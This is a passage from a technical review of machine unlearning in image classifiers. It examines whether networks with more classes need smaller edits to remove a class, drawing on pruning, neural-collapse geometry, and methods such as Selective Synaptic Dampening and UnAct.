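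There is also evidence that newer models can recognise the same class in more than one way. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues searched a vision transformer for the connections it needs to recognise a class. Fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for near-perfect accuracy on the class's images. But searches with different images of the same class found somewhat different sets of connections, and pairs of sets shared 60% to 80% of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues interpret this as redundancy. If they are right, removing one set might leave another that works. In the scene classifier, by contrast, the same 20 units were both nearly sufficient for recognising a class and necessary for it.

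Easily measured properties are unreliable guides to what to remove. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared the largest 10% of individual weights with the 10% that most affected accuracy. The two groups overlapped by at most about 25%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Selectivity can also be misleading. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) found that restoring the normal activity of 36 neurons that responded to speckle noise in an image-reconstruction model did not improve its reconstructions.

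### What 3.9% of a layer adds to the class-count claim

Twenty units are 3.9% of a 512-unit layer, a smaller share than the 10% to 25% that Chang and colleagues had to cut in networks that mostly had fewer classes. One would expect this if models with more classes can be changed with smaller edits. The result also shows that a small cut can be enough for nearly every class in a network, whereas Chang and colleagues tested one class per network.

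The percentages from the two studies do not form a single trend, however, because the methods differ. Chang and colleagues removed neurons from fully connected layers, while each unit in the scene classifier is a convolutional channel. Ranking units by the damage their removal causes may also find a smaller set than ranking them by relevance. Chang and colleagues stopped when accuracy on the target class was near zero, while the scene classifier study stopped near chance accuracy on a balanced test. The second study removed 20 units, a round number, and fewer might have been enough.

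The scene classifier was also wrong on almost half of all images before any edit. Many of its correct answers may therefore have had small margins, which would also let small edits succeed. Bau and colleagues had no version of the network with fewer classes for comparison.

Training can change the effect of an edit even when the number of classes stays fixed. Dropout made single units less important to individual classes in a network with 365 classes. In a comparison of two models with 1,000 classes each, a different first stage of training made the cuts by Wang and colleagues about 11 times as damaging. Differences of that size could produce or hide a trend with the number of classes across networks trained differently.

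## The same kind of network trained on few and on many classes

Training the same kind of network on different numbers of classes is a fairer test of the class-count claim. Researchers have done this several times since 2015, mostly to find out how far they can shrink a network. Their results are relevant to the redundancy explanation, because a network that can lose more of its weights has more redundant ones. The results do not show how large an edit must be to remove a class.

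### Compressing a network for fewer classes

Srinivas and Babu (2015), in *Learning Neural Network Architectures using Backpropagation*, trained a small convolutional network on between two and ten of the MNIST digits. They multiplied each neuron's output by a number that training pushed to 0 or 1, and added a penalty for every neuron left on. With the same settings throughout, the number of neurons left on in a layer of 500 rose almost steadily with the number of digits. The absolute numbers mean little, because halving the penalty in the ten-digit network raised the number left on from 20 to 70 but improved accuracy by only 0.12 points.

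In *Designing Energy-Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks using Energy-Aware Pruning*, Yang, Chen and Sze (2016) pruned an AlexNet trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into three versions, which recognise all 1,000 classes, 100 of them and 10 of them. Each version lost less than 1% accuracy. The table shows the share of weights that remained in four of the eight layers.

| Layer | 1,000 classes | 100 classes | 10 random classes | 10 dog breeds |
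|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 17% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| Fifth convolutional | 26% | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| First fully connected | 8% | 7% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Last fully connected | 22% | 22% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Reducing the number of classes from 1,000 to 100 had little effect on how many weights the network needed, but reducing it from 100 to 10 left few or none in the later layers. The first layer changed least, probably because its simple features are useful for every class. A network trained on ten dog breeds needed about as few weights as one trained on ten random classes, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the number of classes matters more than which classes they are.

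However, they retrained the remaining weights after pruning. A weight that is spare by this measure may have contributed nothing, or retraining may have adjusted other weights to compensate for its loss. Neither kind of spare weight would make a class harder to remove by cutting weights without retraining.

Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, varied the class count in smaller steps. They trained ResNet-18 networks of the same width on CIFAR-10, going from all ten classes down to five, with one fewer each time. They then pruned each network in rounds. In each round, they removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. They defined a network's effective size as the number of weights it had in the round with the lowest test error.

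| Classes | Effective size (weights) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16,312 |
| 6 | 20,392 |
| 7 | 31,869 |
| 8 | 31,871 |
| 9 | 31,872 |
| 10 | 39,843 |

Halving the number of classes from ten to five cut the effective size by 59%, but the decrease was uneven. The size stayed the same from seven to nine classes, probably because of the method. Each round of pruning leaves 80% of the weights, so the possible sizes in this range are about 39,800, 31,900, 25,500, 20,400 and 16,300, and every result in the table is one of these. The results for five and ten classes are only four rounds of pruning apart.

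Effective size also depends on the starting network. When Arora and colleagues kept all ten classes and made the ResNet-18 about 185 times larger, the best pruned version was 3.3 times larger. They also deliberately mislabelled some training images, and the networks with the lowest test error no longer fit all the training data. Effective size therefore measures how many weights give the best predictions after training on partly wrong labels, which is not quite the same as measuring how many of the original network's weights were redundant.

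### Spare layers and bird songs

*Auto-Compressing Networks* (Dorovatas, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2025) measured spare capacity differently, using networks with modified connections between layers. Each layer passes only its own output to the next layer, without the shortcuts used in residual networks such as ResNet-50, and the network's final output is the sum of all layers' outputs. One can therefore classify the image from the sum of the outputs up to any layer.

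This design, trained on 2, 5 and 10 classes of CIFAR-10, reached its full accuracy after 8, 10 and 12 layers, respectively. Five times as many classes required only one and a half times as many layers. An ordinary residual version used its full depth regardless of the number of classes, so a test for spare layers in that version alone would have found no effect of class count.

Brolich, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Target Class Influence on Neural Network Compressibility for Energy-Autonomous Avian Monitoring*, covered a much wider range, from 2 to 501 classes. They trained a small network to recognise bird songs and ran the compression 50 times at each class count. The compression rate, which is the average reduction in storage, working memory and computation, fell slightly as the number of classes grew, then rose again from 201 classes onward. It stayed between about 82%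 and 88%, and Brolich and colleagues caution that the changes may not reflect a clear trend.

They suggest that a network with many classes may share features among those classes more efficiently, which could explain the rise. But the accuracy of both the compressed and uncompressed networks also fell as they added classes. A network that already makes many mistakes may lose little more accuracy when compressed, so a similar compression rate at 501 classes does not imply similar redundancy.

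### More classes usually means more training images

In most of these experiments, the amount of training data grew with the number of classes. Five classes of CIFAR-10 have 25,000 training images and ten have 50,000. The bird dataset had about 2,450 two-second clips per species, or roughly 74,000 for 30 species and 1.2 million for 500. Dorovatas and colleagues note that their number of examples also rose with the number of classes. A network may keep more weights or layers because it has more examples to fit, even if the number of labels itself has no effect.

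How hard the classes are to separate also matters, apart from how many there are. Arora and colleagues generated two artificial datasets with two classes each. A single flat boundary separates the classes in one, and the other needs two boundaries. The second dataset required about twice as many weights as the first.

Even when the design is fixed, a difference remains, because the same design can suit 100 classes better than ten. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 convolutional designs on random subsets of ImageNet's classes and found that a design's performance on all of ImageNet became a poorer guide to its performance on a subset as the number of classes fell.

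A cleaner experiment would keep the images and change only the labels. The two bird networks come close to this. The two-class network separated blackbirds from 29 other common species and background noise, while the 31-class network identified 30 species, apparently the same ones. If so, the recordings were nearly identical and the number of labels rose from 2 to 31, yet the compression rates could have differed by at most about six points.

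CIFAR-100 suits such a test because each image has one of 100 fine labels, such as beaver, and one of 20 coarse labels, such as aquatic mammal. *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) trained networks on three coarse classes, which contain 15 fine ones, then froze the networks and trained a new last layer on the fine labels. Widening the last hidden layer hardly affected accuracy on the coarse labels but improved it on the fine ones. A wide network trained on three labels therefore holds information about distinctions it was not trained to make, and its spare units are not necessarily copies of other units.

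*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) also trained networks on coarse versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and probed their features with the original labels. Both studies examined features, and neither removed a class. Sagun and colleagues kept the hidden layers fixed in their experiments with artificial clusters, but they counted stiff directions. The clone sizes for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from different images.

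Tests with noisy weights have the same problem. *Accuracy and Resiliency of Analog Compute-in-Memory Inference Engines* (2020) simulated chips that store weights imprecisely. The same Wide ResNet tolerated more noise when trained on MNIST than on CIFAR-100, but MNIST's handwritten digits are also much simpler than CIFAR-100's photographs. In *CorrectNet* (2022), Eldebiky, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each weight by a random factor in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. VGG-16 lost accuracy faster than the shallower LeNet-5, and they attributed this to errors growing from layer to layer.

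No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of class count on the size of an edit. Changing only the labels would also change the number of images per class. With 50,000 images, 20 classes have 2,500 images each and 100 classes have 500 each. Keeping 500 images per class would instead reduce the total to 10,000 for 20 classes. If the 100-class network failed after smaller cuts in both versions of the experiment, neither the total number of images nor the number per class could fully explain the difference.

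### How far apart the classes are

Another possible explanation is that classes are closer together when there are more of them, so a smaller change moves an image from one class to another. This is easy to check from the geometry of the last layer in networks trained long enough.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three convolutional designs on seven datasets after training error had reached zero. The features of all training images in a class converged on their average, the class mean. After subtracting the overall average, the class means approached equal lengths, and the angles between them approached the largest equal angles possible. Each class's output weights aligned with its mean. They called this neural collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites later theoretical work on it, including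 a 2025 proof for wide networks trained with weight decay.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1). The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice this cosine, so the distance is

√(2C/(C − 1))

which is 1.49 for 10 classes and 1.42 for 100. However many classes are added, it never falls below √2, or about 1.41.

The margin barely changes either. If the output weights also have length 1 and the biases are zero, an image at its class mean scores 1 for the correct class and −1/(C − 1) for every other class. The margin is therefore C/(C − 1), which falls by 9%, from 1.11 for 10 classes to 1.01 for 100. This drop is far too small to explain why Chang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network needed at most half as many cuts.

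Under neural collapse, the effect of the number of classes on redundancy also depends heavily on how redundancy is measured. For example, a layer of 2,048 units would have 9 independent patterns of activity for 10 classes and 99 for 100. The linearly redundant share of the units would fall only from 99.6% to 95.2%, but the number of units per pattern would fall elevenfold, from about 228 to 21. Neither figure directly predicts the size of a cut, since the units that matter to a class may be few or many in both networks.

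These calculations describe an ideal case. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not collapse in the same way on test images. They remained spread around the class means, and some lay close to a boundary. Researchers usually score an edit on test images, so the spread could matter more than the distance between the means.

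### When classes outnumber dimensions

Equal distances between C classes require at least C − 1 dimensions. A layer with 2,048 features has more than enough for 100 classes, but *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) gives the example of face recognition, where networks may have 512 features and more than 85,000 classes. Language models also have more classes than features, because each item in the vocabulary is a class. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse that language models do not meet, including a small enough number of classes.

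*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) instead studies features and output weights of fixed length. In their theory, the output weights settle into an arrangement that maximizes the smallest distance between any one class and the rest. This is the distance from that class's weights to the nearest weighted average of the other classes' weights. For equally spaced classes it is C/(C − 1), the same as the margin above. It falls to exactly 1 once there are more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions, and stays there up to 2d classes.

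Beyond that, classes crowd together, though slowly if there are many dimensions. The extreme case is two dimensions, where C classes are evenly spaced around a unit circle and neighbours are 2 sin(π/C) apart. This distance is 0.62 for 10 classes and 0.06 for 100.

Some pairs are then closer than others, and similar classes tend to become neighbours. Jiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with only two features on cars, trucks, cats and dogs. Cats and dogs ended up next to each other in all five runs. When the researchers forced them to opposite sides of the circle, accuracy was 89.95%, compared with 91.90% and 92.13% for the other two arrangements. Removing cats from such a network would probably disturb dogs more than trucks, whereas with equally spaced classes, no class is closer to cats than the rest.

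### More rivals for the same class

Even at equal distances and equal redundancy, an edit is more likely to cause an image to be misclassified when there are 99 other classes than when there are 9. Suppose an edit adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the score of every class. The largest of 9 noise values is about 1.5 on average, and the largest of 99 is about 2.5. An image with a margin of 2 would usually still be classified correctly in the first case and misclassified in the second.

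The table shows this calculation for an image with the same margin over every rival class. To keep the arithmetic simple, the calculation adds noise only to the rival classes' scores.

| Margin, in standard deviations | Chance of beating one rival | Chance of beating 9 | Chance of beating 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 87% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 81% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 54% | 0.1% |

The calculation is an instance of a general rule. Zheng (2017), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, showed that a single function describing how well a classifier separates right from wrong classes determines its accuracy at any number of classes. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2020), in *Predicting Classification Accuracy When Adding New Unobserved Classes*, give the rule in a simple form. If p is the probability that an image's correct class outscores one randomly chosen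 wrong class, the expected accuracy with k classes is the average over all images of

p^(k − 1)

The rule assumes that the classes are drawn independently at random from one large pool and that the score for one class does not depend on which other classes are present. Networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 do not meet these conditions exactly.

After a 10% cut, the CIFAR-10 network in Chang and colleagues' pair of ResNets recognised 67% of its target's images. Under the rule, if p were the same for all nine rival classes, it would be about 0.956, the ninth root of 0.67. With the 99 rivals in CIFAR-100, the same p gives 0.956 to the 99th power, or 1.2%, close to the 1% that the CIFAR-100 network recognised. The extra rivals alone could therefore account for the whole gap at that cut, with no difference in redundancy.

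But 1.2% is the lowest accuracy the rule allows. If the cut had caused a third of the images to be misclassified every time and left the rest unaffected, accuracy would be 67% with any number of competing classes. Damage that varies between images would give an accuracy between these two figures.

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, Gaussian noise left the CIFAR-10 network with 79% accuracy on the classes it was meant to keep. The same simple calculation predicts about 7% for the CIFAR-100 network, but its actual accuracy was 56%. Either the damage was uneven, or the noise was weaker relative to that network's normal activity, or the class scores did not vary independently.

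The independence assumption is doubtful because similar classes share units, so noise in one unit moves their scores together. If the 99 other classes behaved like 20 independent ones, the predicted accuracy on the CIFAR-100 target would be 41% instead of 1.2%.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two explanations without any further training. After the cut, they would compare the CIFAR-100 network's score for the target class with its scores for only nine other classes, chosen at random, and repeat this with many random sets of nine. If accuracy on the target rose to about 67%, the number of other classes would explain the gap. If it stayed near zero, the cut must have damaged the target's score more than it did in the CIFAR-10 network.

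If competition from other classes explains the difference, an unlearning edit to a 100-class network can stop after removing less information about the target class, because some other class will outscore it anyway. A linear probe would then probably recover more of the removed class from that network than from one with ten classes.

### Losses that the average hides

Having more competing classes can also reduce accuracy on the classes an edit is meant to keep, and average accuracy is a poor way to tell which ones are affected. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy.

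| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly affected, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

They counted a class as affected if a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. About 50 of the 1,000 classes would meet that threshold even if pruning affected all classes equally, so the 68 affected at the lightest pruning are weak evidence of an uneven effect. The 372 affected at 70% pruning are stronger evidence, although overall accuracy had fallen by less than two percentage points. More of the affected classes gained than lost relative to the average, but the losses were larger.

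Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely, damaged classes less unevenly. Two 8-bit versions significantly affected 119 and 144 classes and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 and 0.6 points.

On CIFAR-10, removing 90% of the weights significantly affected only two of the ten classes. Hooker and colleagues suspect that the remaining weights were enough for so few classes. This fits the redundancy explanation, but the network was a Wide ResNet, and CIFAR-10 images are smaller and easier to classify.

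The images that pruning affected most suggest that similarity between classes matters too. The researchers selected ImageNet images for which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks. The unpruned networks classified only 39.8% of these images correctly, so many probably had small margins before pruning. In a study with 85 people, participants judged that 43.6% of a sample of these images required telling apart very similar classes, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, compared with 8.9% of other images.

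Later experiments with other kinds of change, by Nanda and colleagues and by Vigna and Bontemps, found similarly uneven losses.

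## Shrinking the weights a class depends on

Removing a unit also removes whatever it contributed to other classes. Selective Synaptic Dampening (Foster et al., 2023) instead shrinks individual weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It assumes that an over-parameterised network has enough redundant weights for some to have specialised in the forget set. If few have, the edit will either change almost nothing or damage other classes.

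### Choosing and shrinking the weights

The first step estimates how important each weight is to a set of images D, using the diagonal of the Fisher information, which approximates the diagonal of the Hessian in a trained network:

F_i(D) = average over D of (∂L/∂θ_i)²

Here θ_i is the weight and L is the loss on one image. A weight has high importance for a set of images if small changes to it would strongly affect the loss on them. The method calculates each weight's importance for the forget set, D_f, and for all the training data, D. Calculating it for D is slow, but an operator can store the result and reuse it for later requests.

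The next step selects every weight for which

F_i(D_f) > α F_i(D)

and multiplies it by

β_i = min(λ F_i(D) / F_i(D_f), 1)

The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be before the method shrinks it, and λ sets how strongly the method shrinks it. The made-up example below has three weights of 0.8 and a λ of 1.

| Weight | Importance to forget set | Importance to all data | Ratio | New value, α = 10 | New value, α = 20 |
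|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 0.0015 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.060 | 0.005 | 12 | 0.067 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.060 | 0.020 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The target depends equally on all three weights, but the method doesn't change C because C is also important for the other data. Foster and colleagues also describe a cruder rule that zeroes every weight with any importance to the forget set. This would ruin the network, since most weights have some importance to that set.

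The ratio also works well when features are copied. Suppose ten identical units replace one unit and split its outgoing weight equally. The gradient for each copy's incoming weights is then a tenth as large, and the importance a hundredth as large, on both sets of data. The ratio stays the same, so the rule selects the matching weights in all ten copies or in none.

Foster and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Removing the class "rocket" changed 1.7% of the parameters and lowered accuracy on rockets from 80.90% to 0%. Accuracy on the other 99 classes fell from 76.27% to 74.54%. The edit took two minutes, compared with 30 for retraining.

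### Why removing "baby" failed

With the same settings, α = 10 and λ = 1, removing the class "baby" lowered accuracy on the other classes from 76.38% to 44.05%. Raising α to 20 still removed the class completely but left accuracy on the others at 72.98%, close to a retrained network's 73.10%. Foster and colleagues had tuned the settings on only two classes, neither of them "baby".

One possible reason is overlap between classes, because CIFAR-100 also has classes for boys, girls, men and women. Another experiment by Foster and colleagues gives a rough measure of this overlap. They retrained networks on CIFAR-20, which is CIFAR-100 with only its 20 broad labels, such as "people", and left out the images of one fine class. They then checked how often the networks still gave images of that class the right broad label.

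| Class | Accuracy lost on other CIFAR-100 classes after dampening (points) | Images given the right broad label without training on the class |
|---|---|---|
| Baby | 32.3 | 80% |
| Sea | 2.7 | 91% |
| Rocket | 1.7 | 11% |
| Mushroom | 0.7 | 10% |
| Lamp | 0.3 | 23% |

The two classes that most resemble others in their group caused the largest losses. But "sea" overlaps with its group at least as much as "baby" and caused far smaller losses, so overlap alone doesn't explain the losses.

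In a Vision Transformer, removing "baby" lowered accuracy on the other classes only from 88.93% to 88.59%. That model had 85 million parameters, compared with the ResNet-18's 11 million, and was pretrained on a large image collection. Its design and threshold (α = 5) also differed, so this comparison alone cannot isolate the effect of size or pretraining.

Later experiments suggest that neither was necessary. In *UnAct*, Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) repeated the "baby" edit on their own ResNet-18 with the original α and λ, varying only the batch size, the number of images processed together when measuring importance. Accuracy on the other classes was 72.8% with batches of 64, 6.1% with 256 and 2.0% with 512.

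Batch size matters because the calculation averages the gradients within a batch before squaring them. Gradients from different classes partly cancel in a mixed batch, while those from a batch containing only the baby class probably cancel less. Larger batches would then raise the ratios and push more weights over the same threshold.

With settings tuned on five other classes (α = 50, λ = 0.5 and batches of 64), dampening removed "baby" and left 77.28% accuracy on the rest, compared with 77.79% after retraining. A small network with no pretraining therefore had enough specialised weights for this class to be removed with little loss of accuracy on the others. The original failure was mainly due to a badly chosen threshold, though overlap may be why "baby" needed a higher threshold than "lamp".

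Size and pretraining did not guarantee a successful edit either. Muizz and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and tried 30 combinations of α and λ. With the combination that worked best on average, removing ships reduced accuracy on the other classes to 9.6%, and the model still recognised 43.2% of aeroplanes after that class was removed. Their model was pretrained on a smaller version of ImageNet than Foster and colleagues used, so broader pretraining may still help.

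*Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) automates the tuning by replacing the fixed threshold with a percentile. The size of the forget set then determines what share of the weights the method edits. For a class that makes up 1% of the data, the formula selects less than 1% of the weights. The method removed the class "baby" from the ResNet-18 and left 76.10% accuracy on the other classes.

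### Thresholds for 10, 20 and 100 classes

Muizz and colleagues also searched for the best dampening settings on three datasets, using the same ResNet-18 design and removing five classes from each, one at a time. The best selection threshold, α, rose from 8 for CIFAR-10 to 15 for CIFAR-20 and 50 for CIFAR-100. A higher α selects fewer weights, so this seems to support the claim that models with more classes need smaller edits.

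Much of the rise is arithmetic, however. All the training data include the forget set, so if the forget set is a fraction q of the data and D_r is the retain set,

F_i(D) = q F_i(D_f) + (1 − q) F_i(D_r)

The ratio F_i(D_f) / F_i(D) can therefore never exceed 1/q, which equals the number of classes when all classes are equally common, so a threshold of 50 could not select any weights in such a ten-class network. Averaging gradients within batches makes this limit approximate, but it is still clear in the results. Dampening did almost nothing on CIFAR-10 once α reached 10, or on CIFAR-20 once α reached 20.

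A fairer comparison is how much more important a weight must be to the forget set than to the retain set. Rearranging the formula gives this ratio as (1 − q) / (1/α − q). As an illustration, the table shows the ratio for the best thresholds.

| Dataset | Highest possible ratio | Best α | Equivalent threshold against retain set | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 36 | 3.63% |
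| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 15 | 57 | 0.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50 | 99 | 0.23% |

The sixfold rise in α shrinks to less than threefold, and tuning could account for the remaining increase. On CIFAR-20, α = 12 with a different batch size worked almost as well as 15, and it converts to 28.5, below the value for CIFAR-10. The best α for CIFAR-100 was also the highest one tried. The share of weights changed falls as the number of classes grows, but the target class also shrinks from 10% of the training data to 1%.

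Thresholds vary widely even when the number of classes hardly changes. Foster and colleagues used 10 for CIFAR-100 but 50 for photographs of 105 celebrities, because faces resemble each other more. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (2024) used thresholds of 14, 2, 2, 2 and 6 for the five classes of one text model. Schoepf and colleagues found that thresholds between about 10 and 80 worked for removing rockets from a CIFAR-100 network, but only 5 to 25 worked for the same images in a CIFAR-20 network. Rockets were 1% of the data in both cases, so the limit on the ratio was the same. But in CIFAR-20 they shared a label with other vehicles, which may have left fewer weights used only for rockets.

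### Choosing channels by activity

Muizz and colleagues designed UnAct to work without gradients, labels or retained data. In a ResNet-18, it edits only the last block, whose 512 channels feed the output layer. It runs images of the target class through the network, ranks the channels by average activity, and shrinks the weights into and out of the most active ones. It can rank the channels again and repeat the edit, for up to 20 rounds. Like Chang and colleagues' relevance ranking, UnAct does not check whether other classes depend on the same channels.

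Other work supports concentrating on late layers. *FiCABU* (2025), a design for an unlearning processor, dampened weights more strongly in late layers than in early ones, and preserved accuracy on the remaining classes better than uniform dampening did.

UnAct and dampening both reduced target accuracy to 0% in the ResNets when given every training image of the target class. Muizz and colleagues measured each edited network's distance from a retrained one by adding the difference in accuracy on the target class to the difference on the other classes. The distance, averaged over the five classes, was at most 0.50 points for dampening and 1.15 points for UnAct. UnAct was closer to the retrained network on CIFAR-10, while dampening was closer on the other two datasets and changed far fewer weights there.

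Dampening became unreliable when it had only some of the target's images. With five images on CIFAR-10, its average distance was 89.85 points, compared with 0.21 for UnAct. A version of dampening that needs no labels reached 67.07. In some cases the whole network collapsed, and in others it still recognised most of the target's images. With 1,000 of the 5,000 images, dampening's distance was still 25.12.

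One reason may be the limit on the ratio. Five images are 0.01% of the training data, so the limit rises from 10 to 10,000, and a threshold of 8 is no longer strict. Importance estimates from five images are also noisy. Choosing the best α between 5 and 50 for five images barely helped, and the distance was still 87.47. UnAct avoids the problem by fixing the number of channels in advance. Its accuracy on the remaining classes never fell more than 2.45 points below that of a retrained ResNet.

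In the Vision Transformer, UnAct's average distance was 11.49 points, compared with 33.74 for dampening. But after five requests in a row on CIFAR-100, accuracy on the remaining classes was higher with dampening (77.1%) than with UnAct (70.8%).

### One layer, three class counts

UnAct's tuning results are a better test of the class-count claim than the dampening thresholds. The table shows the distance from retraining after one round, by the number of channels shrunk. Before any edit, that distance was 94 points for CIFAR-10, 90 for CIFAR-20 and 81 for CIFAR-100.

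| Channels shrunk, out of 512 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90.0 | 82.4 | 58.6 |
| 26 | 80.8 | 60.7 | 11.6 |
| 52 | 61.6 | 25.5 | 1.1 |
| 128 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 256 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 17.2 |

Shrinking 52 channels was enough to remove a class from the CIFAR-100 network but left the CIFAR-10 network far from the goal, even though the CIFAR-100 weights were shrunk the least. The edits multiplied the weights by 0.3 for CIFAR-100, 0.1 for CIFAR-20 and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. With 128 or more channels, the distance from the goal probably comes mostly from damage to the other classes, and that damage also grew with the number of classes.

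These results are stronger evidence for the claim than the pair of ResNets that Chang and colleagues edited, because they average over five target classes and the edited layer always had 512 channels. CIFAR-20 and CIFAR-100 also contain the same photographs. The networks still differed in accuracy and number of images per class, and the original network for each dataset was trained with only one seed. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) argues that such tests need several seeds.

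Activity for a class was more spread out across channels when the network had more classes. Muizz and colleagues found that the most active quarter of the channels carried 83.7% of the target class's total activity in the CIFAR-10 network, 74.6% in the CIFAR-20 network and 64.0% in the CIFAR-100 network. The easier removal may therefore not be due to each class depending on fewer channels. Smaller margins or more competing classes fit the data better, although a channel's effect on the score also depends on its outgoing weights. The same channels carried a growing share of the other classes' activity, from 19.1% to 25.2%, which helps explain the extra damage.

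The small edits also left much of the information about the target class in the networks. Muizz and colleagues retrained the edited networks for ten steps, with five target images in each step. After UnAct, target accuracy rose to 36.8% on CIFAR-10 and to 83.6% on CIFAR-100, slightly above the original 81.0%. After dampening, it rose to 68.1% and 40.2%, respectively. A network never trained on the class reached at most 1.2%.

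### Weights that serve only the target

Dampening assumes that some weights matter mainly to the forget set. *Learning with Unlearning* (Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang, 2026) found very few such weights. The researchers calculated each weight's importance to the forget set and to the retain set separately, then grouped the weights by whether they mattered mainly to the forget set, mainly to the retain set, to both, or little to either. Only 0.06% of weights mattered mainly to the forget set, while about 90% mattered little to either. The cutoffs were percentiles, so these shares partly depend on which percentiles the researchers chose.

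The groups receive different treatment. The method resets weights that serve only the forget set and protects those that serve only the retain set. For shared weights, it takes the gradient that would raise the loss on the forget set, g_f, and removes the part that lies along the gradient for the retain set, g_r:

g_f − (g_f · g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

For example, if g_f is (3, 4) and g_r is (0, 2), the result is (3, 0). A small step in this direction barely changes the loss on the retain set, but a large step can still change it noticeably.

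Other evidence suggests that classes rarely have weights of their own. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* compared retraining only the weights with the largest gradients for a class against retraining a random selection. Retraining the high-gradient weights left 92% to 96% of aeroplanes recognisable from the network's features, and retraining random weights left 95% to 97%. In a network trained without aeroplanes, 39% were recognisable.

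Shared weights cause the most trouble when the target is a subclass of a larger class. After Vahedifar and colleagues removed a subclass from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the network still classified 74.3% of the subclass's images correctly, compared with 24.0% after retraining. They attribute this to the subclass sharing almost all its important weights with its parent class.

Dampening made the opposite error, removing too much, when Foster and colleagues used it to make a ResNet-18 forget the baby images in the "people" class of CIFAR-20. The edited network labelled only 8.85% of baby images as people, while a network retrained without them labelled 80.03% of them correctly. Accuracy on the remaining images also fell, from 82.45% to 79.25%.

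## Unlearning in networks made wider or pruned first

Selective Synaptic Dampening and UnAct edit an existing network as it is. Two groups of researchers changed a network's capacity before unlearning, and their findings seem to conflict. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that unlearning works better after pruning has removed most of the weights. Alon and Dar later found that it usually works better in wider networks.

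### One design at 21 widths

Alon and Dar trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 networks at 21 widths each, and a three-layer fully connected network at 13. The networks ranged from about 2% of the standard number of channels up to the standard number, so "wider" here means closer to the usual size. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The forget sets contained 200 to 1,000 images from a few classes, and most images of those classes stayed in the retain set.

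Of the five methods they compared, four use the forget set:

- Random labelling trains the network on the retain set together with randomly relabelled forget images.
- SalUn does the same but changes only the weights with the largest gradients for the forget set.
- NegGrad+ lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set.
- SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained images and to differ from them on forgotten ones.

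The fifth, L1-sparsity, trains only on the retain set and adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight, which pushes unneeded weights to zero.

Settings that suit a standard network may suit a narrow one badly. Alon and Dar therefore tuned every method separately for each width and goal by minimising

(1 − λ) × distance from the goal + λ × rise in error on validation images

where λ, between 0.1 and 0.5, sets how much ordinary accuracy counts. With three runs of everything, this took 64,656 unlearning runs.

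Unlearning can aim for privacy or for bias removal. For privacy, the loss on forgotten images should match the loss on unseen images of the same classes, so that a membership inference attack does no better than chance. Bias removal treats the forgotten images as having taught the network something wrong, so the network should misclassify as many of them as possible. An edit can rarely achieve both goals. If a network recognises 80% of new images in a class, privacy requires it to recognise about 80% of the forgotten ones too, while bias removal aims for 0%. An attacker could identify images forgotten for bias removal by their unusually high loss.

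For both goals, networks wide enough to fit their training data usually came closest to the ideal combination of successful unlearning and low test error. Part of this advantage existed before unlearning, because wide networks also tend to classify new images better. Alon and Dar therefore measured how far each network moved from its own starting point. The wide networks still made more progress in unlearning, usually with a reasonable increase in test error, while networks with a training error above 10% changed little on either measure.

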